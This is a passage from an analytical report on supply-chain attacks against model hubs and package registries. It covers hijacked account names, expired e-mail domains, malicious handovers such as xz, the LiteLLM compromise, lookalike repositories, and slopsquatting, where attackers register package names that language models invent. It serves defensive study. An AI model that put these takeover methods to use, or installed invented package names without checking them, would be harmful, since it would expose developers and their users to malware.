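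Users get no such warning when a model is transferred before its original account is deleted. Suppose a publisher buys the school and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face forwards the old name, so programs that use it keep working and nobody has a reason to edit them. The school then deletes its empty account, and the forwarding continues. If a stranger later registers the school's name and creates a model with the old title, the forwarding stops and the programs load the stranger's model without showing an error.

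In the second case, the old name has no owner, but the publisher hasn't abandoned the model. The publisher may update it every week and answer every question, so a user who checks whether it is still maintained will see no problem on the publisher's page.

The damage depends on how a program loads the model. If the program accepts pickle files or custom code, the stranger can run code on the user's machine. Even if the program reads only safetensors files, the stranger can supply a model that gives wrong answers. Saraf and Balassiano give the example of a model that detects cavities in dental images, which could produce incorrect diagnoses if replaced with a malicious version.

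### Demonstrations on Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry

Companies that never visit Hugging Face can still be exposed, because cloud providers offer its models in their own catalogues. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. Google puts a green tick on the ones it has verified as deployable.

Saraf and Balassiano compared this catalogue with the accounts on Hugging Face and found several verified models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted names and uploaded a model with hidden code that connected back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they got into the environment it ran in. This was a dedicated container with limited access, so they did not reach Google's wider systems. But a customer who chose the model, falsely reassured by the green tick, would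 have let a stranger run code inside a service the customer trusted.

The researchers did the same with Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent. They obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that receives requests for the model, which gave them initial access to the user's Azure environment. They later removed the hidden code from both models. Both cases were demonstrations, and the researchers don't describe any attacker using the method.

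Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have gone and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. This should stop most takeovers through Vertex AI, because an old name will often stay unused for more than a day. But if the scan only checks whether the author's account exists, it would miss a name that someone re-registered since the previous scan. Unit 42 describes no similar change at Microsoft. It also found several exposed models on Kaggle, which offers thousands of models from Hugging Face.

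Researchers searched GitHub for programs that load models from Hugging Face and checked whether each model author's account still existed. Thousands of repositories, including some well-known projects, referred to a name that a stranger could register. Some of these names returned an error, and others still forwarded to a new owner.

The researchers don't give an exact count or say how many repositories they searched, so we can't tell what share "thousands" represents. They also found exposed names in documentation, example notebooks and default settings, some of which would cause harm only if a user ran the example or left the setting unchanged. Still, old names clearly stay in use for a long time, as the broken references to Runway's deleted model also suggest.

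### Hugging Face's rule on old names

Hugging Face has known about the problem since 2023. *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* describes how Legit Security, which sells software security tools, renamed a test account and found that anyone could take the old name. Its researchers then used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect the names of models once hosted on the hub. They checked which names now forwarded elsewhere and found tens of accounts whose former names were available. They suspected there were many more, since the archive had not saved every page.

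As a demonstration, Legit Security took over the former name of ai-forever, an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for popular names. According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, this mechanism automatically retired the old names of the most popular models and datasets, and staff had to retire less popular ones by hand. It had not caught ai-forever's former name, which Hugging Face blocked only after the report.

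Legit Security's co-founder told The Information that hundreds of thousands of developers' apps could have been corrupted. This figure seems to be based on the number of downloads. One app can download the same model many times, so probably far fewer apps were exposed.

Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published a rule on the reuse of deleted account names. A March 2025 copy of its *Repository Settings* sets out who may rename or transfer a repository but does not cover deleted accounts. In a mid-2026 forum thread, *How to change your username*, a user who had searched the documentation could not find out whether an organisation keeps its old name after a rename, or how long old links work.

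The most recent evidence is from June 2026, when Gu and colleagues wrote that Hugging Face "allows reusing deleted account names". Their data collection ended in December 2025. Hugging Face has fixed several of the problems they reported, but they don't say whether this was one of them. As of June 2026, strangers could probably still register deleted names in general. Hugging Face may withhold some popular ones, but outsiders can't see which.

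Gu and colleagues also found that a stranger could take over the web address of a deleted app without using its owner's old name. Hugging Face makes each address by joining the account name and the app name with a hyphen. Both names can contain hyphens, so apps from two different accounts can get the same address. If both apps exist, Hugging Face adds random characters to the newer one's address. Once the older app is gone, the plain address becomes available to the other account.

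This can put other websites at risk because some embed these apps in their pages. The researchers found 152 such sites, and nine of them (6%) still pointed to the address of a deleted app. If someone else claimed that address, visitors would see a stranger's page inside a site they trusted. Nine is a minimum, because ordinary search engines don't index embedded apps well and the specialised one the researchers used probably missed many. The researchers managed to warn eight of the nine sites. Owners often delete apps, and they deleted 5,069 in 30 days in April and May 2025.

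Reusing an abandoned name can also put its new owner at risk. On Hugging Face, an access token for a private app stayed valid for 24 hours, even if the token's holder deleted their account. If someone else registered the name and created an app with the same title within that time, the previous holder could use the old token to access it.

### How GitHub and GitLab treat old names

GitHub also forwards old names, so it has the same basic problem. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns owners that forwarding stops if they create a new repository under the original name. However, GitHub has a public rule that prevents strangers from taking some names.

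Under GitHub's *Username reference*, in a copy from July 2026, GitHub checks each public repository when its owner renames the account. It permanently retires the combination of old account name and repository name in any of these cases:

- The repository contains an action (a reusable step for automated builds) that GitHub lists on its marketplace.
- People cloned the repository more than 100 times in the week before the rename.
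- Automated builds used it more than 100 times in that week.

GitHub also retires the old names of public container images with more than 5,000 downloads. A stranger can still register the old account name but can't create a repository or image there with a retired name.

The rule protects the names most useful to an attacker, but its threshold leaves out a lot of software. A repository with 90 clones in the week before the rename gets no protection, although at that rate it would be cloned almost 4,700 times a year. A project used mainly at the start of each university term could miss the threshold if its owner renames the account in July. Abandoned projects are probably more likely than busy ones to fall below it.

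Gu and colleagues recommend that model hubs restrict the reuse of important names, as GitHub does. With a public threshold, owners could at least check whether their old names are safe, instead of having to ask Hugging Face, which keeps its list internal.

As a sensible precaution, an owner can also try to protect an old name by registering it again and leaving the account empty. But to prevent name hoarding, GitHub forbids people to keep inactive accounts just to reserve names for future use, and it may remove or rename such accounts.

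GitLab, another site for hosting source code, will sometimes give an inactive owner's name to someone who asks for it. Under GitLab's *Name Squatting Policy*, staff write to the owner, write again after a week, and wait another two weeks. If the owner doesn't answer, staff rename the owner's account and release the name. This takes about three weeks, half as long as PyPI's procedure for abandoned projects. The policy is fair to a newcomer with a good use for the name, but any program that still relies on the old address then depends on the newcomer.

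### Deleted package names on PyPI

When the owner of a PyPI project deletes it, PyPI lets other users register the name. In *Revival Hijack* (2024), the security company JFrog counted more than 22,000 deleted packages with reusable names that had either had more than 100,000 downloads or spent more than six months on the registry. Owners were deleting an average of 309 projects a month.

PyPI doesn't let anyone, including the new owner, reuse the file name of an earlier release, and the file name includes the version number. If the old package stopped at version 1.4, the new owner can't publish a different 1.4, but can publish 1.5. A program that requires exactly 1.4 then fails to install, while one that accepts any version from 1.2 onwards gets the new owner's 1.5. In JFrog's test with its own packages, pip installed the update without warning that the publisher had changed.

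JFrog registered the most popular deleted names itself and uploaded empty packages under them so that attackers could not take the names. These packages had nearly 200,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems may have made many of those downloads, but requests for a package can clearly continue long after its owner has deleted it.

JFrog also documented a real attack involving pingdomv3, a package for working with a website-monitoring service. The package's owner deleted it in the spring of 2024. Within days, a new account registered the name and published a version that looked harmless. A later version checked whether it was running on a particular build system and, if so, tried to fetch and run another program. PyPI then removed the package.

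Deleting a package frees its name for someone else to register while other people's programs still depend on it. The owner may mean well, since old code can mislead people, but PyPI's "archived" status is safer because it lets the owner announce that work has stopped and keep the name.

### Expired e-mail domains

Registries usually let people reset a forgotten password by e-mail. If a maintainer's address is at a personal domain and the registration expires, someone else can buy the domain and receive the reset message. Datasets that rely on expired domains have the same weakness, but buying a maintainer's domain can let a stranger publish new versions of every package in the account.

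In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) examined the maintainers' email addresses for 1.63 million npm packages and found 2,818 at expired domains. An attacker who took over those accounts could have published new versions of 8,494 packages. The researchers did not try to take over any accounts, and two-factor authentication would have protected some of them. Some of the owners may still have been active, since a maintainer can forget that an account uses an old address.

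In May 2022, someone used this method on ctx, a small Python package whose last release was from December 2014. They bought the maintainer's expired domain, recreated the e-mail address and reset the PyPI password. They then published versions of ctx that sent environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys, to an outside server. PyPI's incident report estimates about 27,000 downloads of the malicious versions between 14 and 24 May, many of them probably by services that copy the whole registry. Reddit users raised the alarm after noticing that PyPI had a new release even though the source repository had not changed for years.

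The person responsible said it was security research. Unlike Unit 42's demonstrations, it collected real credentials from people who had not agreed to take part, so for them it was an attack, whatever the motive. The same person also took over the PHP package phpass by registering the name of a GitHub account that its owner had deleted.

PyPI now checks for expired domains. In *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025), it reported that it had marked more than 1,800 e-mail addresses as unverified since early June 2025 because their domains were expiring. PyPI doesn't send password resets to unverified addresses. It checks domains every 30 days, which should usually be often enough because owners normally get more than a month to renew before anyone else can register the name.

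Accounts that have been active since the start of 2024 also need a second login step. Accounts without one belong to people who haven't used PyPI since then, many of whom have probably abandoned their projects. The domain check is especially useful for these accounts because the owner doesn't have to do anything. However, it can't detect a domain that somebody bought before the checks began, or one that the owner sold before it expired.

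### Projects handed to newcomers

A takeover can also happen with the owner's consent. In 2018, event-stream, an npm package for processing streams of data, had around two million downloads a week, but its author, Dominic Tarr, had not used it for years. Tarr handed it over to a stranger who, he later explained, "emailed me and said he wanted to maintain the module".

In September 2018, the new maintainer released event-stream 3.3.6, which required an additional package called flatmap-stream. A week later they published version 4.0.0, which no longer needed it. Anyone who looked at the newest version would have found nothing wrong, but programs that accepted only the 3.x series kept installing flatmap-stream. In October, a new release of flatmap-stream added code to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app. Developers discovered the malicious code in late November.

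The attack on xz took much longer to prepare. Most Linux systems include xz, a set of tools for compressing files, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work on it. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. In 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that updates were too slow and pressed Collin to add a maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and publish releases.

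In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor that could let its creator run commands on some Linux computers through their remote login service. On 29 March, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reported it after investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had mainly reached test editions of Linux distributions. If it had gone unnoticed for a few more months, it might have reached a very large number of computers.

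Neither project was abandoned by this report's definition, because both owners still answered messages. If no one is left to respond, no one can hand the project over unless the registry steps in. The risk is greatest when an owner is still present but has lost interest or needs help. The xz takeover made the project look healthier, because two people were now making regular commits.

Refusing all offers of help isn't a good solution, because it would also turn away developers like those who took over OpenAI's Gym and revived it. Tarr and Collin had little way of knowing that their volunteers were malicious. Jia Tan did more than two years of real work before adding the backdoor, so checking for a long record of good contributions would not have exposed the plan.

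### The compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Although a company develops it and often publishes new versions, it was compromised twice in 2026.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account of the second attack. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally put the master key to an experimental internal tool in a public repository. The tool used AI agents to propose code changes. The company quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it.

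On 10 October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool. There they found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave them control of all its repositories. They used this access to steal two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM's release system had strict approval rules, and the attacker first tried to get a malicious change approved. When that failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions.

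A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that it could publish more often, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the owner's token would probably have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

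The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had frozen the releases by 13:23. The container images, ready-to-run copies of the software, stayed available until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

The security company Wiz estimated that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times in those two hours or so (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). This figure does not measure the number of victims. The malicious code collected credentials and ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen cloud accounts to see which AI models they could use. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed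 a breach.

A check for abandonment would not have warned LiteLLM's users, because the project had a paid team, frequent releases and someone responsible for security. Its popularity helped the malicious version spread, since many systems automatically install the newest release. The malicious version of LiteLLM was downloaded more times in under two hours than that of ctx was in ten days.

But having an active team also shortened the attack. LiteLLM froze its PyPI releases about half an hour after learning of the problem, while the malicious versions of ctx stayed up for ten days and the malicious code in flatmap-stream went unnoticed for more than six weeks. Some of the difference is probably due to better scanning by security companies since then.

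### How much abandonment explains

The cases vary in how much they had to do with abandonment.

| Case | State of the project beforehand | Source of access | Attack or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai-forever, 2023 | Active under a new name | Old account name | Demonstration |
| Models on Vertex AI and Azure, 2025 | Author's account deleted | Old account name | Demonstration |
| pingdomv3, 2024 | Deleted by its owner | Old package name | Attack |
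| ctx, 2022 | No release for more than seven years | Expired e-mail domain | Attack, described by its author as research |
| event-stream, 2018 | Owner present but no longer interested | Handover | Attack |
| xz, 2024 | Owner active but overworked | Handover | Attack |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Active, with a paid team | Uncancelled key | Attack |

Abandonment made the takeovers of ctx and the cloud catalogue models much easier, because nobody renewed the domain or kept the name, but it doesn't explain what happened to LiteLLM. In several cases the weak point was an account name, e-mail address or key that the owner had stopped using but had not secured. Abandoned projects are likely to have more of these, but active organisations have them too, especially after they change their names or try new tools.

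We can't estimate from these seven cases how often attackers choose abandoned projects, because the cases were included for being well documented and researchers chose some of the targets. No public dataset of attacks seems to record whether each target was maintained beforehand. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020), an early dataset of 174 malicious packages, sorts them by how the malicious code got in and what it did. Many entries in such collections are new packages with names that resemble a trusted one, so they never had an earlier maintainer.

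A useful dataset would also need a comparison group. In the May 2026 survey, 12.1% of heavily used repositories were dead. If researchers found that 12 of 100 hijacked packages had been abandoned, abandoned packages would seem no more likely to be hijacked than others. If 40 of the 100 had been abandoned, the risk for abandoned packages would be almost five times as high as for others. The researchers would also have to determine whether each project was already abandoned when the attacker arrived, because the attacker's commits and releases can make an abandoned project look active.

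## Lookalike names and package names invented by language models

In typosquatting, a user requests the wrong name and gets files from a stranger who has registered it. The classic cause is a spelling mistake in an install command. The trusted name still belongs to its owner and delivers the right files, unlike in a takeover, such as those Unit 42 demonstrated on two cloud platforms, where even the right name delivers a stranger's files. Retiring old names doesn't prevent typosquatting, because the impostor's name may never have had an owner before.

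*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 1,200 documented attacks over six years that relied on confusing package names.

### How abandonment could help an impostor

When an owner withdraws a popular model, its users look for a copy, and anyone can upload one. After Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, many users moved to copies under other accounts. This behavior is well documented, but there doesn't seem to be a published case of an attacker exploiting it with a malicious copy.

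A project that changes its name leaves several names that all look official. Someone who learned reinforcement learning with Gym and vaguely remembers that it has a successor might guess the new name wrong. Renaming could plausibly lead people to an impostor's page in this way. Researchers have counted renamed models on Hugging Face, but apparently not how often this happens.

Old tutorials and forum answers also keep recommending packages that no longer exist, and language models learn from such text. A 2026 test found names of removed packages among the models' suggestions, but it didn't measure whether anyone installed something harmful as a result.

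### Lookalike models and datasets on Hugging Face

*TypoSmart* (2025) notes that names on Hugging Face, unlike those on PyPI, include the owner. An impostor can therefore keep a model's name and change only the owner. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warns of strangers who register organisation names that resemble or exactly match those of known organisations.

If an organisation has no account on the hub yet, an impostor can register the exact name it would use, which is often easy to guess. Gu and colleagues found that 4,329 (51%) of 8,462 organisations with apps on Hugging Face had the same name as an organisation on GitHub.

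In June 2025, researchers at Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology presented the first large search for lookalikes on the hub. They compared models with the 100 most downloaded models, and datasets with the 100 top trending datasets. They also searched organisation names.

| Type | Number examined | Lookalikes found | Further findings |
|---|---|---|---|
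| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful characteristics |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation, based on a sample |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they don't show that datasets are the worst affected. For models, 10.4% of 1,574 is about 164, or one in every 6,200 models examined.

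Most of the lookalike models showed no sign of harm, probably because similar names are normal on a model hub. People who fine-tune or compress a model usually keep its name and add a word or a number. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) notes that a small name change that would be a warning sign in a package is part of the usual convention for models. Ordinary typosquatting detectors will therefore miss attackers who follow the convention. The paper could not identify any typosquatting incident involving a model.

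A search based on the 100 most popular models would also miss most imitations of withdrawn or half-forgotten models, so it reveals little about the effect of abandonment.

### The repository that posed as an OpenAI release

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a report by a security company, describes a May 2026 incident in which a repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The repository's description was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's own documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a program included with the files. On Windows, this program installed malware that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attempt failed on other systems. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

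By then the repository had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had seemingly auto-generated names that followed one of two patterns.

Like other download counts, this one doesn't show how many people were affected. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files, including requests that fetch only information about a file. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the figures are not deduplicated by user. A single script making about four requests a second could have produced 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Anyone who did download the files was safe unless they then ran the program on Windows. But the repository did reach the top of the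 list, where real visitors would have seen it and might have taken its popularity as a sign of quality.

This case did not involve abandonment. OpenAI had released the genuine model only in April, according to The Hacker News (2026), and it remained available under OpenAI's name. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained a nearly identical malicious program. Their names resembled those of recent models or of ordinary user-made versions of them. The attackers seem to have targeted people looking for new models, who may not yet know which account is the right one.

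### Apps that share a web address

Two different names can also produce the same address. Hugging Face builds an app's address by joining the account and app names with a hyphen, so an app called "school-recipes" in the account "cookery" would have an address containing "cookery-school-recipes". Once that app is gone, an app called "recipes" in the account "cookery-school" would get the same address.

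Gu and colleagues found hyphens in the names of 439,887 (47%) of the 938,602 Hugging Face apps they examined. For 99.8% of these, at least one account name that could produce the same address was still free. If deleted apps have hyphens as often as others, about 2,400 reusable addresses would appear each month at the deletion rate the researchers observed. Most of these addresses probably have few visitors left. In an incomplete search, the researchers found only 172 apps embedded in other websites.

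For a visitor, this works like a takeover, because the address is correct and belongs to Hugging Face. But retiring the names of deleted accounts would not prevent it, so Hugging Face would have to retire the addresses too.

### How researchers count invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note which package names it invents, register one of them and wait for the model to recommend it to other people. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. A developer can fall for it without mistyping a name.

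The attack works at least in principle. Spracklen and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration in which a researcher published a package under an invented name. People downloaded it, and other software came to depend on it.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often language models invent package names. They took some of their prompts from popular Stack Overflow questions. For the rest, they had a language model write a programming task from the description of each of the 5,000 most popular Python packages and the 5,000 most popular JavaScript packages. They gave the prompts to 16 models, which produced 576,000 code samples, and checked the package names in the samples against those of real packages.

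On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and at least 21.7% of those that open models recommended did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. These figures leave out any invented name that an attacker had already registered, since that package exists.

Checking package names against PyPI can also count correct answers as mistakes, because some Python modules come with the language and are not on PyPI. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which tested eight models in four programming languages, reports an average hallucination rate for Python of 32.3% when these modules counted as invented and 24.7% when they didn't.

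Import names cause a similar problem. A developer installs the image package Pillow, but the program imports it as PIL. A researcher who looks up the program's import names on PyPI could wrongly conclude that the model made a mistake.

### Repeat measurements on newer models

For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026. The models produced 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked the suspicious names against the live registries, using two methods per registry on two separate days. A name counted as invented only if no such package existed when the model answered. Churilov also removed the import names of real packages, but only those on a list of about 1,157 common ones.

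Invented names ranged from 3.63% to 5.02% of all package mentions. Before these corrections, Churilov had reported 4.62% to 6.10% for the same answers.

This is slightly below the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024, but the older figure has not had the same corrections. The uncorrected range for 2026 includes 5.2%, so there is little sign that commercial models have improved. The true rates for 2026 may also be higher than measured, because the prompts had been public since January 2025 and the models may have seen them in training. All five models date from March 2026 or earlier, so later ones could do better.

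The change is clearer for the best open models. DeepSeek's model invented 4.80% of the package names it suggested, about the same rate as the commercial models. Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48% of the package names it suggested (48,330 of 100,896).

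All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Of these names, 54 were one character away from the name of a real package. An attacker who registered one of those 54 might catch both people who mistype the real name and people who copy a model's mistake.

Churilov did not test coding agents, which can look up a package before they install it. Looking up information seems to help, since the eight models in the defence study cut their rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% when they received retrieved information along with the question. But an agent may also install a package without anyone reading its name.

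The best evidence on agents is a single case from the security company Aikido. An invented npm name that combined two real ones first appeared in a set of 47 instruction files that a language model had written for coding agents. The name spread, and agents tried to run the nonexistent package. In January 2026, an Aikido researcher registered the name before an attacker could. The case shows that agents can act on an invented name, but it doesn't show how often they do.

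### Invented names that someone registers

Churilov also found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) were on a registry about six months later. One of these packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or companies may have registered some of them to keep attackers from taking the names.

The list of 104 names that all five models invent had been accidentally public during those months. Only one of them was registered, about the same share as among the unpublished names. This is mildly reassuring, but the main comparison was so small that it would probably have missed an increase in the share registered from 1% to anything below about 10%.

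In the same study, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed. Another 15 had belonged to npm packages that were later unpublished, 14 of them before the test. Those 14 come closest to a measured link between abandonment and bad suggestions, but they are few compared with the 536 npm names the models invented outright. We also can't tell whether a model learned a removed package's name from an old tutorial or arrived at it by chance, or whether the package's owner had abandoned the work or moved it.

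### What registries check when someone publishes a new name

Anyone with an e-mail address can publish on PyPI or npm. Neither registry reviews a first upload, but both apply automatic rules to the package's name. PyPI rejects names on a prohibited list and treats some spelling variants as the same name, such as those that differ only in using a hyphen or an underscore. On npm, an organisation can own a scope, a prefix under which only it can publish.

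When npm removes a malicious package, it can leave an empty placeholder under the name. Of the 23 names with a history of malware, 13 were such placeholders. Churilov calls names with this history natural targets for slopsquatting, but no one else can register these 13 while npm holds them.

These rules block many invented names, but far from all. Churilov sent an early version of the shared list to PyPI and to Socket, a security company. PyPI replied that outsiders could still register 41 of the more than 100 Python names on the list. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names.

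A stricter rule could reject every new name that closely resembles an existing one, but registries already hold too many names for that to be practical. In July 2026, PyPI had about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 81 were within two characters of a real package, and many honest developers would probably choose names just as close. The rule would suit Hugging Face even less, because people who publish an improved version of a model are expected to keep most of its name.

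## How behaviour changes without notice

A program can request the right name, get files from the right owner and still behave differently from last month, although its developer has changed nothing. If nobody told the developer, this is silent drift. It can happen in three ways:

- **Updated artefact:** the owner replaces the weights or settings behind an unchanged name.
- **Changed surroundings:** the model files stay the same, but a library that loads or runs them changes.
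- **Stranded correction:** someone fixes a fault in one place, such as the project's source code, and the fix never reaches the copy that people download.

A correction that is never released leaves the downloaded copy unchanged. The project's description may then no longer match that copy, so users may read that a fault has been fixed while their copy still has it.

### One classifier on two dates

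Suppose a recipe website uses a classifier from a model hub to label recipes that contain nuts. On 1 March its developer runs the classifier on 1,000 recipes with known answers, and it labels 940 correctly. On 1 September the developer loads the model by the same name and repeats the test with the same recipes and program.

If the owner uploaded new weights in June, the score might fall from 940 to 930. More than ten labels could have changed. For example, if the new weights corrected 15 old mistakes and made 25 new ones, 40 labels would be different. The libraries are the same as in March, so the developer can confirm the cause by loading the model's March commit, which should bring the score back to 940.

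Suppose the owner has changed nothing, but the website's server has installed a newer version of the library. By default, the old version read the first 500 words of a recipe, and the new one reads only the first 250. Short recipes still get the same labels. Some long recipes mention nuts only near the end, and if the classifier now misses 30 of them, the score drops to 910. Reinstalling the March version of the library fixes the problem, but loading the March commit doesn't, because the model files are identical.

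To illustrate a stranded correction, suppose the owner discovers in April that the training data wrongly listed coconut as a nut. The owner retrains the classifier and puts the new weights on the project's GitHub page, but forgets to update the hub. The September test gives 940 again, with the same 60 mistakes. The developer would have to test the GitHub version as well to find the difference. If 20 of the 60 mistakes involve coconut, and the new weights correct all 20 and add no new ones, that version scores 960.

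A model and its libraries can change in the same month, and the effects can partly cancel out. The total score may then stay at 940 even though many labels have changed, so it is safer to compare the answers one by one. For a model that writes text, the developer should also run the test twice on the same day, because such models often choose words partly at random.

### New files under an old name

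Most programs that load models by name are exposed to updates. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 applications on GitHub that use trained models and have at least 100 stars. In the February 2024 versions of their code, only 47 (12%) specified a model version. The others would get whichever version was current at the next download, unless they kept their own copy.

Models that companies run on their own servers can also change without notice. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts names such as gpt-4o, which the provider can point to a newer version, with dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which stay fixed. The provider can change the weights, the built-in instructions or the safety filters behind an undated name. *Silent Updates* (2026) counts an undisclosed change to a safety filter as a silent update even if the weights are the same. Downloadable weights don't guarantee a stable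 version either, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes, because the owner may update the public copy.

It is harder to tell how often owners replace the files behind a name. Ajibode and colleagues counted 1,282,874 file changes across 52,227 language models on Hugging Face. Of these changes, 524,419 (41%) were to weight files, and another 34% were to data and configuration files. Only 3,471 of the models (6.6%) had a version number in their name. The paper's abstract describes the 41% as the share of weight changes that owners did not label, but according to its results, it is the share of all file changes that involved weights.

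The researchers compare the 3,471 version numbers with the 524,419 weight changes and conclude that most updates are unlabelled. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the count seems to include first uploads. The paper gives an average of 12 changes per model that had any, which implies that about 44,000 of the 52,227 models had a changed weight file. Large models also often store their weights in several files, so one update can count as many changes. The researchers detected changes by comparing file hashes and did not test whether the models behaved differently.

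They also found that many owners publish each new version in a separate repository. This makes the newest version harder to find, but it protects existing users, because the old name keeps the old weights. Where owners did use version numbers, users could learn little from them about what to expect. Versions such as v2 came with more changes on average than versions such as v1.1 (31 against 10), but the kinds of change did not differ significantly.

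In *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024) studied what owners change, using a random sample of 50,000 Hugging Face models from November 2023. They refined a language model's instructions until it agreed almost perfectly with human judgements on small samples of 35 commits, then used it to sort all 235,128 commits by type.

The most common commit types were training infrastructure (73,438 commits), output data (72,393) and project metadata (64,377), and a commit could have more than one type. These types don't separate harmless changes from ones that alter a model's answers. The paper's example of an "output data" commit added a weights file, which could hold different weights or the same ones in another format.

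First uploads also complicate this study's file counts. Across about 380,000 models, the researchers counted 381,570 edits to .gitattributes, a Git configuration file. That is about one per model, and a new repository normally starts with this file, so they evidently counted creating a file as an edit. Many of the 137,669 edits to the most common weights file must therefore be first uploads.

Some commits could alter a model's output without changing its weights. In one of the paper's examples, someone added a setting to the image generator mo-di-diffusion to make it work with another method of producing images. A program that loads the latest version would pick up the new setting automatically.

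Owners can tag a state of a repository as a release, but only about 550 of the 380,000 models had tagged releases. Castaño and colleagues compared the files of 173 releases from 27 of these models. The owners had mostly changed the values of the weights and left the model's structure alone. An old program may fail with an error when it tries to load a new structure, but it loads new weights in the same structure normally. The 27 models are a small and unusual group, partly because the researchers chose models whose files were practical to download.

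### Library changes with and without an error

A library can change its behaviour without changing the names or inputs of its functions. *PCREQ* (2025), a paper on upgrading Python libraries, describes a project that used a library to score predicted labels. The old version of the library ignored special labels, such as the one that separates two pieces of text. The new version treated them as invalid and stopped with an error.

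The error was inconvenient, but it let the developer see that something had changed. If the new version had counted the special labels as wrong answers, the project's reported score would have been lower, with no sign of the cause.

Public problem reports mostly cover changes that somebody noticed. *From Release to Adoption* found 118 reported problems with the software environment in projects that reuse trained models. Of these, 42 involved incompatible versions, including mismatches between a library and a model. Developers are much more likely to report a program that won't start than a classifier that makes ten more mistakes than before.

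*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes an invented example of a change that causes no error. After an upgrade of the transformers library from version 4.31.0 to 4.38.0, a Llama 2 chat model answers a question about the capital of France with "France France France". The weights are the same, but three settings of the tokenizer differ:

- The padding that brings short inputs up to a common length has moved from the right side to the left.
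- The padding symbol, which was previously unset, is now the marker for the end of a text.
- The tokenizer no longer uses its older mode.

According to the answer key, the padding symbol ruins the output, and the fix is to choose a different symbol and move the padding back to the right. The exercise is made up, so it isn't evidence that the real upgrade harmed anyone. But it shows the diagnosis realistically, since the agent has to find which of three changed settings is harmful and reject three wrong explanations from colleagues. A real developer would have an easier time with an answer this absurd than with one slightly worse than before.

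### Corrections that stay on one site

Many model projects keep their training code on GitHub and publish the finished model on Hugging Face. No standard tool synchronizes the two, so someone has to copy each relevant change by hand.

Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, examined 904 Hugging Face models in 325 families, each a group of models that share a GitHub repository. They compared the timing of about 140,000 commits on GitHub and 17,000 on Hugging Face, and sorted the families into eight patterns.

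The most common pattern, called "disperse", accounted for 39.4% of families. In these families, activity on GitHub and the hub overlapped little, with long delays, often because one site stayed active while the other became inactive. On average, changes on GitHub took 15.82 days to appear on the hub.

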